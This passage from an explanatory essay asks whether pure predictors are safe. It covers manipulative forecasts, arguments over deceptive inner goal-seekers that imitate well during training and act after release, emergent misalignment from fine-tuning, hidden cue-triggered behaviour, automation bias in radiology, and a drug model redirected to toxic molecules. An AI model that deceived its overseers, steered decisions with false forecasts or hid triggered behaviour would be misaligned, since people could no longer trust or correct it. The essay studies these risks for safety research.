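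Total viewing time rises both when a recommender learns people's tastes and when it changes them, so it cannot show which happened. A convincing test would randomly assign people to different recommenders for months and measure their preferences outside the platform. The covert-chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues had roughly this form and found little effect, but its chatbot had not been selected from many versions for its success in changing users.

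### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to train once on a fixed set of past examples, but the model then becomes steadily more out of date, which is a serious problem for a video service that adds new material every day. People could also restrict the model to questions about the past, where its answer can no longer affect the outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this and finds that questions about the short period between the end of the training data and the model's construction are relatively safe but limited. Questions about an imagined different past allow much more, but the model's answers may still reflect what really happened.

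Fixed records can also mislead people about what to do. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The patients with asthma had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so using the prediction to treat them less would have been dangerous. A prediction can also cause harm and still prove accurate after release. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast and those patients die, the forecast looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in medicine.

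Developers can also refuse to select models by their results after release. They would then give up a normal part of product development, along with the gains in accuracy and training speed that selection brought to the simulated recommenders. Chen and colleagues tested their recommender in live experiments on YouTube, and a company that keeps whichever version performs best in such experiments is acting as an outer loop. Even if every company stopped doing this, customers would still tend to choose the forecasters with the best record, including any whose forecasts had come true because people believed them. The restraint premise would therefore have to cover customers' choices as well as developers'.

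Other designs change what the predictor is rewarded for. The counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads, and the Scientist AI programme tries to train a predictor whose answers do not depend on their consequences. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* examines whether a scoring rule alone could make honest forecasts score best when people do read them. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can get arbitrarily close to this, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But the penalties become extremely uneven. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the true probability by up to one point, and the designers want reports within 0.01 of the truth. Under the paper's rule, an error near a probability of two thirds is then penalised about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half, so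 a model trained on it might learn very little in the range where penalties are small.

Such a rule would still not protect the bank. When there are several fixed points, it favours either the highest or the lowest, so its designers would have to know which one they wanted. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, the paper proves that no scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

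Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by making conditional forecasts. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and both statements stay correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects infections only through that decision. But conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to influence events. Suppose regulators can choose between two plans for rescuing a bank, which would succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster honestly reports both figures, the regulators choose the better plan and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.69. If it falsely gives the better plan a probability of 0.2, they choose the worse one. Its forecast for the worse plan is accurate, so its expected loss is only 0.56, and the false claim goes untested because the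 regulators never try the better plan.

Hudson, who gives an example with these numbers, proposes giving each of two forecasters its own score minus the other's. Steering the regulators towards a more predictable plan then improves both forecasters' own scores equally, so neither gains from it, but a forecaster can still gain by being more accurate than its rival. Hudson proves that the decision maker can identify the best action under this scheme if both forecasters know the true probabilities, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this.

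Hudson also tested the scheme in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on their own scores, in a way that accounted for their influence, became more accurate about the actions people chose but much less accurate about the rest, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained in competition kept improving on both counts. Competition between two differing predictions also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training that ignores the forecast's influence, such as training on historical data. The simulation is far simpler than any real decision, and the proof does not cover forecasters with different information. Hudson's uniqueness result also means that developers are unlikely to get this protection unless they build it in deliberately.

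## Language models trained only to predict text

A model fitted to text that people wrote before the model existed is subject to little of the feedback that affects recommenders and published forecasts, because its predictions cannot change that text. The training premise therefore holds about as well here as it does for the drug classifier. Language models trained this way are also the most capable pure predictors that anyone has built, so they are the best available test of the goal premise. The chatbots that most people use begin as text predictors, but developers then train them further by reinforcement and connect them to tools.

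### Predicting the next token

Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the tokens of a document so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. For a document of *T* tokens, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_{\theta}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gave it. This is the drug classifier's loss with many thousands of possible labels instead of two, and the document itself supplies the right ones. To write new text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

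In training, a language model predicts each token from the document's earlier tokens, not from its own earlier outputs, so it can't lower its loss by steering a passage towards something easy to continue. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls a predictor "myopic" if, after training, it still makes each output the best prediction it can instead of choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict.

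To achieve low loss on text about people, a model needs some grasp of what they want. Suppose a training document is an email exchange about a used van. The seller has told a friend that he must sell by Friday, a buyer offers £9,000 on Thursday evening, and the seller's reply begins "Accepted". A model that ignores the deadline might give that word a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. One that connects the deadline to the offer might give it 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. Across a vast number of such passages, training favours models that infer what the people in a text want, what they know and what they will probably try next.

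*Conditioning Predictive Models* extends this to the world around the writer. It compares the collection of training text to a camera. To predict what the camera will show next, a model needs some representation of things outside the frame that might move into it. The paper doubts that a capable model could represent only the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. It expects the model to represent things farther from the author in less detail, because they add less to its accuracy.

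A prompt gives the model evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 received only a heading for a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, and it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a good forecast of what an article with that heading would contain. When the heading also named a research group's technical report, the model wrote as if it were presenting a solution. The researchers could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only its prediction of what such a report would claim. This version of GPT-3.5 had received further training after learning to predict text, so the test illustrates how prompts work more than it measures how a pure predictor behaves.

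### Goals in the text and goals in the model

Three different claims about such a model are easy to confuse:

- It represents goals. The model that connected the seller's deadline to the offer did this, and a good predictor of people could hardly avoid it.
- It produces text in the voice of someone who has goals. Given the opening of a ransom note, it will continue with demands.
- It pursues a goal of its own, choosing outputs for what they will bring about.

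Only a model that pursues a goal of its own violates the goal premise. To see the difference, suppose someone asks for three letters about a strike, from a union organiser, the factory's owner and a local priest. A model that merely adopts voices will write letters that pull in different directions. A model with its own goal, such as getting people to build more computers, would tend to bend all three towards it, including where the supposed writer has no interest in computers. (A more patient model might write three ordinary letters and wait for a better opportunity, so the comparison can't rule out a goal.)

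Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, similarly distinguishes a simulator from its characters. A simulator is not a single persistent agent, and its characters need not pursue the objective it was trained on. For example, a character in a language model's story does not try to minimize next-token loss.

Researchers have not settled what kind of system results from training a model to predict text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists candidates including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of people, an agent that tries to minimise its loss, and an agent that only pretends to predict while it seeks power. It concludes that knowing only that a model was trained to predict is not enough to use it safely for any purpose, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs might be arbitrary.

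### The argument from imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend predictors of human behaviour. They define an imitation learner as a supervised learner trained to do what a person would do in a given situation, such as write the next word. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly in both respects, and an advanced imitator should be good at imitating them. They conclude that anyone who predicts catastrophe from such a system must carefully defend every step of the predicted scenario.

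Human behavior is weak evidence that a model imitating people would not seize control, because nobody has seen how a person with the power to dominate everyone else would behave. If one person in ten would take total control given the chance, history would look just as it does now, since nobody has had the chance. We therefore can't tell from history whether people are unwilling to take total control or only unable to, and an imitator with abilities beyond any person's would be in a situation that its training data do not cover. Human behavior is better evidence that an imitator would not cause extinction, since people often show that they want their families and friends to live. But an imitator could still seize power and rule badly without killing everyone. Much of the reassurance comes from expecting an imitator of people to have roughly human abilities, which would limit its power but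 is little evidence about its motives.

Cohen and Hutter reconstruct and reject six arguments that advanced imitators would be dangerous. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes control of the whole.

### A subroutine that directs attention

Yudkowsky remarked that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of his argument in *Dreams of Friendliness*, a subroutine within the predictor directs the predictor's attention, with the goal of making the prediction accurate. The subroutine recognises that control over humanity and its resources would help with most goals, so it tries to gain that control.

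Cohen and Hutter point out that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, and world domination is a poor way to achieve it. Their main reply is about how the subroutine would model the effects of its own actions, as any agent must. In the van example, the subroutine might choose between examining the seller's deadline and examining his grammar. On a narrow model, that choice affects only which calculation runs next and how accurate the prediction is. On a wide model, it also changes the state of a chip in a building on Earth, and might affect other things through that chip.

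Both models fit everything the subroutine has observed, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible outside effect until it finishes. The narrow model is much simpler, and a good reasoner prefers the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. The subroutine would therefore have no reason to look for effects on the outside world and would be unlikely to discover any.

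One objection is that the wide model needs nothing extra, since a system that predicts people must already model Earth, including its computers. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of Earth covers the actions the subroutine actually takes, but to choose between actions, the subroutine must also evaluate those it won't take. For that, the wide model needs an added rule that edits the state of one particular computer to match each option. The narrow model doesn't need this rule because it takes the options as inputs.

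This is a good answer to the argument as stated. It relies on the same preference for simple explanations as the sealed-room theorem of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, and it has the same gap, since nobody has measured which model is simpler for a real network to learn. It is most convincing for a predictor whose outputs have never affected the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that training data can include text influenced by a model's close predecessors, which would give the model some evidence of how predictions like its own affect the world. Even so, a subroutine whose only goal was to get the current prediction right would gain nothing by using that evidence to change the future.

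### An inner goal-seeker that waits

The argument from deceptive alignment drops the assumption that the inner goal is accurate prediction. Hubinger and colleagues set it out in their 2019 paper on learned optimisation. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators, noting that the original examples are reinforcement learners and that evidence about one kind of algorithm may not carry over to another. Their version has four steps:

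1. Training might produce a network that works out what a person would do and reports the answer.
2. It might instead produce a network with an inner goal-seeker, whose goal has nothing to do with imitation.
3. The goal-seeker understands that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it if the network imitates badly, and that its outputs after release will affect the world.
4. It therefore has the network imitate well throughout training, which preserves its goal, and acts on the goal once people release the system.

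The two networks have the same training loss. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that training might produce the deceptive one, not that it is more likely to.

Cohen and Hutter dispute the third step first. An inner goal-seeker would exist only because it helped the network predict, so it need not share people's natural sense of living in a lasting world. Its world could begin when an input arrives and end when the network returns its probabilities. It would not need to regard the network after the next parameter update as "itself", or to have any view about what it is. A goal-seeker that plans across updates therefore needs extra beliefs that training does not reward, which makes it a less natural product of training than the argument assumes.

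Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the goal-seeker could protect itself. To imitate well, the deceptive network must contain a component that computes what a person would do. During training, the goal-seeker only lets that component's answer through, which they say a rock could do. Each round of training adjusts the parameters towards better prediction, and the goal-seeker's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions. The goal-seeker can only choose whether to approve the answer, which gives it far too little control to cancel the adjustments to its many parameters.

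The two components might share parameters, in which case training could not simply overwrite one and keep the other. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If its developers stop training it on audio, its ability to identify artists decays as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They expect the goal-seeker to decay in the same way, but they admit that this depends on the network's design and that their argument is not conclusive.

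Their caution is justified because, although a rock would do as well as the goal-seeker, training replaces the goal-seeker only as fast as doing so improves the predictions. If the goal-seeker took up a small part of a very large network, replacing it might barely improve the predictions, and it could decay slowly. The reply shows that deception has no advantage in training and probably a small disadvantage, but not how many training steps it would take to remove it.

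The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Hubinger is also the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which describes text prediction as "relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents" and predictors as the easiest known case of the problem, because their objective is so simple. But the paper calls for tools that inspect a network's internals to cover the remaining risk, whereas Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents.

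### Demons, stories and plans that nobody carries out

Cohen and Hutter answer the other four arguments more briefly.

- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will later slip in harmful "mistakes". Those beings would have to choose which world to imitate, and happen to choose ours. Cohen and Hutter answer that it is simpler to suppose that the data come from such a world directly, without the beings. If the longer story were really the simpler one, people should believe it about their own lives too.
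- David Krueger suggested that "achieve this optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal rule and pursue it by taking over the world. The reply is that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and even very careful human work looks nothing like a plan that first conquers the world to make sure.
- Branwen wrote a story in which a model takes its recent text to be the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues accordingly. Cohen and Hutter respond that the author it imitates would be human. Human authors can describe a character taking over a fictional world, but they don't know how to take over the real one.
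- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but reply, much as Karnofsky did about tools, that computing a plan does not carry it out.

The replies to Branwen and Yudkowsky depend on what people attach to the model. A human author could easily write a character who deletes a company's files. If a model generates such text and a program executes whatever commands appear in it, the program could delete real files. Cohen and Hutter set out to rule out only human extinction, a far greater harm.

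### Asking for more than people can do

Cohen and Hutter assume that the data come from people and that the model goes on predicting people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains how a faithful predictor could end up predicting an AI instead. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. Prompting a model with signs of superhuman work likewise gives it evidence that the author is an AI.

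With made-up numbers, suppose that one document in a thousand comes from an AI. If people and AIs are equally likely to write a certain dull essay, the probability that an AI wrote it stays at 0.1 percent. Now take a brilliant piece of research that one human document in a million would match, but one AI document in ten. The odds in favour of an AI author are

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.1}{0.999\times 0.000001}\approx 100$$

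so the probability is about 99 percent. A good predictor would then write what it expects an AI to write. If it also expects many advanced AIs to be hostile, it may produce research designed to manipulate the reader, although the predictor itself has no wish to manipulate anybody. The goal premise can hold perfectly in such a case and still give no protection.

This can happen as long as the predictor can represent the possibility of hostile AI, as people already do, even if it lacks superhuman ability and has seen no real examples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares such a model to a human researcher who tries hard to do what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. The paper also reports that one version of GPT-3.5, asked for an article on the future of AI, ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". That version had received training beyond prediction,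 which may have encouraged the attribution.

People could write prompts that describe a world in which a human author is more likely. The paper suggests a world where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, or one where safety researchers have survived a nuclear war and kept working. This helps only up to a point, because a hostile AI that already existed might be able to fake any evidence in the prompt. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI existing and 1 in 100,000 to the described events really happening, a fake becomes about ten times as likely as the real events. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, but they would have to catch nearly all of it, and a hostile AI could still influence what people write.

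The paper's most dependable remedy is for users to request only work that a person or group of people could plausibly have produced. They could try increasingly demanding prompts and stop once the answers no longer improved, because demanding more would make the model more likely to predict what an AI would write. Users would give up the superhuman answers that many people would want from a powerful predictor, so this remedy depends heavily on the restraint premise.

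### Hostile behaviour without rewards

Experiments since 2025 have tested how supervised fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a small, specialised set of examples, changes a language model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model was hostile on subjects unrelated to programming, expressing a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, though none of the examples mentioned such things. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

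*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards as interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and what the flaws implied about the person supplying the code seems to have mattered.

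Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors in the advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

The fine-tuning in these experiments trained the model only to match examples, so supervised training can turn a well-behaved model hostile. But GPT-4o was not a pure predictor before the fine-tuning, because its developers had already trained it against a reward. Wang and colleagues also used a version without safety training, which became misaligned to a similar degree, though its developers had trained that version against a reward as well.

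Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to a test on pure predictors. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on secure or insecure code, twice each, and had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Insecure code made two of the 12 significantly more misaligned in both runs and three more in one run. Those three included DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, which had learned only to predict text. The insecure-code version of the DeepSeek base model scored 1.3 points worse than the secure-code version in one run and 2.3 points worse in the other, and only the second gap was statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the assistant built from that base model, the gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points.

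Reinforcement learning is therefore probably not necessary for the effect, though the evidence is weak, with significant results in only two of four runs on two models. The assistants may have had more alignment to lose, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. They also found that hostility usually emerged after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided the effect while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Developers can stop in time only if they test for hostility during training.

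### A learned character

The leading explanation is that the model takes on a different character. A predictor can infer from code with concealed flaws what kind of author wrote it, much as it can infer from very strong chess moves that a computer is playing. A malicious or sarcastic author is more likely than a competent assistant to write such code, so training on it shifts the model towards writing as those authors would, including on subjects other than code.

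Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour best. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the misaligned versions' answers. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

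In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced features of this kind to stories about villains and domination in a set of a million web documents. Fine-tuning models on those stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. This fits the difference between representing a villain and speaking as one. A model can train on many stories about villains without harm, but training on answers in a villain's voice teaches it to answer that way.

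It is less clear why the misbehaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training. Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone if training penalises other changes to its behaviour. Without the penalty, it learns general misalignment, which gives a lower loss and is more stable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's range of characters also deteriorates, so that it becomes worse at telling them apart. The two processes could happen together.

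The misaligned models reveal their hostility in answer to casual questions, whereas a deceptive model pursuing a hidden goal would stay quiet and wait. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful than the original model did, and that the ratings shifted again after corrective training. The experiments measure what a model says in single answers, such as that it wants to rule the world, and not whether it would work towards that goal over months. They are good evidence that supervised training can give a model a harmful character, but almost no evidence for or against hidden long-term goals.

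Developers can't easily predict the character from the training examples. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that harmless-looking data can make a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that examples with almost no effect on their own can have a large effect when mixed with others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small released model, on answers that exploited the grading of low-stakes tasks, each paired with an instruction to do whatever passed the grader. When tested under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7 percent of the time, about the same as before the training. When only a fifth of the examples were exploitative and the rest were ordinary answers paired with an ordinary instruction, that rate rose to 15.7 percent.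 The rate under the ordinary instruction did not change.

Clarke and colleagues showed why with a harmless version of the experiment. They told a copy of the model to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time. Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the first data set, so training can link the German influence to the task instead of the name. The added lists have the same task without the influence, so training links the influence to the name.

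A simple statistical association explains why the model's behaviour changes when a particular cue appears. No plan is involved, although the model looks much like an inner goal-seeker waiting for its moment. The association is as hard to find by testing as a hidden goal would be. Someone who tried the German-speaking model under every name except Michael would have received only English answers.

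## Screening, protein and drug models whose outputs people review

A program that scores X-ray images writes no text and imitates no characters, so it raises fewer doubts about the goal premise than a language model does. Medicine and biology use many predictors like this. Experts read the output, and the right answer often becomes known later, so these are probably the best conditions for the review premise. These systems also give some idea of how much people can gain from prediction alone.

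### A trial in breast screening

Sweden's standard procedure is for two radiologists to read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading by radiologists with software support.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The developers labelled more than 10,000 cancers using biopsy results, and included earlier images in which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. A predictor trained this way can outperform its reviewers, because it learns from what later proved true as well as from what radiologists thought at the time.

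The procedure had four steps:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists knew the score throughout, but they read the images without the marks before looking at them with the marks.
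4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take difficult cases to a joint meeting. Their instructions were to recall the riskiest 1 percent unless the alarm was obviously false.

A radiologist read every image, and the software made no recall decisions. But its score alone determined whether a second radiologist also read the image, so in this respect the output took effect without review.

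*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table combines them with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With software | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
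| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the software found more cancers than those working without it, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer.

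The rates in the table correspond to about 82 cancers between screenings with the software and 93 without it. The higher share found at screening therefore comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found there, and much less from the drop between screenings, which could be due to chance. (The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in cancers between screenings, and it did.)

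Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but about 420 were found in the group screened with the software and 355 in the other. Some of the difference may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, in which case the software helped radiologists find them early. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

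The trial is still strong evidence that experts working with a predictor can do better than experts alone. But it measured only the combined result, so it can't show how often a radiologist noticed that the software was wrong.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Experiments can measure this directly by giving reviewers wrong suggestions on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image appeared beside a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

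| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Experience reduced it here, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these images wrong. The size of the effect may be different in a clinic because, as Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the ratings.

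In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 examinations unaided and then again six weeks later with commercial software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised a false alarm.

The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the software missed fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the software. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less actively, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. But they did better with the software on women it had falsely flagged, correctly clearing 39 percent of them, compared with 21 percent unaided. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*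 describes one healthy woman whose images six of the ten readers wrongly marked when unaided. Only two did so with the software, even though it had put three low-scoring marks on the images.

The readers seem to have treated a weak mark as something to check and the absence of a mark as reassurance. If reviewers generally do this, it is a problem for the review premise, because they can examine what an answer contains much more easily than what it omits. Armstrong raised the same concern about summaries of plans.

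Other experiments found weaker effects, at least among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the software reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with advice that researchers had altered in 30 percent of cases. The radiologists followed the altered advice about a third of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

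Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a language model with deliberate errors in three of its six answers reasoned less accurately than those who could consult the unaltered answers. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI, so the problem probably comes from how people take advice in general.

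Reviewers can also reject good answers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a screening study of 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram before deciding whom to recall. They recalled 57.2 percent of the women whom only the two radiologists had flagged, but just 4.6 percent of those whom only the software had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22 percent of those flagged only by the software had cancer, compared with 2.5 percent of those flagged only by the two radiologists. The radiologists apparently demanded much stronger evidence when the warning came only from software. It was not yet known how many cancers they missed as a result, because follow-up was still under way.

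### How weak review can accompany good results

The Swedish trial and the automation-bias experiments are compatible. Suppose the software misses a share *m* of cancers. If its marks raise a radiologist's detection rate by *g* on the cancers it finds, and its silence lowers the rate by *l* on those it misses, the overall change is

$$\Delta=(1-m)\,g-m\,l$$

Taib and colleagues' result puts *l* at 0.32. If *g* is 0.10, which is only a guess, software that misses a tenth of cancers raises detection by 0.090 − 0.032, or about six cancers in every hundred. The gain disappears once the software misses about 24 percent of cancers. In July 2025, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a study that likewise found that software made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas.

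Good results can therefore come mainly from an accurate predictor, even when the reviewers are poor at catching its mistakes. This is fine for screening, where a mistake harms one patient and the gains to others can outweigh it. Good average results are much less reassuring when a single accepted answer could do catastrophic harm, because the average can improve without the worst case improving.

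Some faults don't show up in individual answers. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's performance across a population.

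The review also describes an audit of software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past medical spending as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The software had predicted spending accurately, so a doctor who checked its predictions against the bills would have found nothing wrong.

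People who rely on a predictor may also get worse at catching its mistakes. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations) before and after software that highlights growths became routine. In procedures done without the software, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent after. The study covered only three months on either side of the change, and the patients in the two periods may have differed, so Sánchez treats the result as an early signal.

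### AlphaFold

Biology provides the best case for what prediction alone can deliver. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or longer. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain. It is largely a supervised predictor, because it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined. Its predictions cannot change how a protein folds.

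The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) and Google DeepMind maintain a free database of the predictions. By October 2025 it covered over 200 million proteins, and more than three million people in over 190 countries had used it. By March 2026 it had over 3.4 million users, and EMBL's bioinformatics institute, EMBL-EBI, announced that month that it had added predictions for millions of protein complexes (groups of proteins joined together). About 1.7 million of these predictions met the threshold for high confidence and went into the main database, and another 18 million are available separately. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized both protein structure prediction and computational protein design.

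A laboratory can check an AlphaFold prediction by determining the protein's structure independently. Laboratories have done this for far fewer than the 200 million proteins in the database, so most of the predictions are unchecked. Researchers rely on AlphaFold's accuracy on the proteins that laboratories have tested and on the confidence it assigns to each prediction. They still need to run experiments before using a predicted structure for anything important, such as designing a drug. The usual harm from a wrong prediction is a failed experiment.

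AlphaFold is good evidence that a system can be very useful without acting in the world. It had unusual advantages, though. Biologists had spent decades determining protein structures for it to learn from, and an instrument can measure the right answer to each question, which isn't possible for a constitution or a research agenda. People must also do a great deal of further work before a predicted structure leads to a cure.

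### Reversing a drug model's score

Human review offers no protection if the reviewer wants harmful outputs. Drug designers use models that generate possible molecules and score them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. In a 2022 demonstration, Fabio Urbina and colleagues turned this penalty into a reward. The system produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design.

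The researchers withheld operational details, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the study doesn't show that the candidates would have been as harmful as predicted. The review cites it only as evidence that someone can redirect a system built to design medicines with little more than a change of sign.

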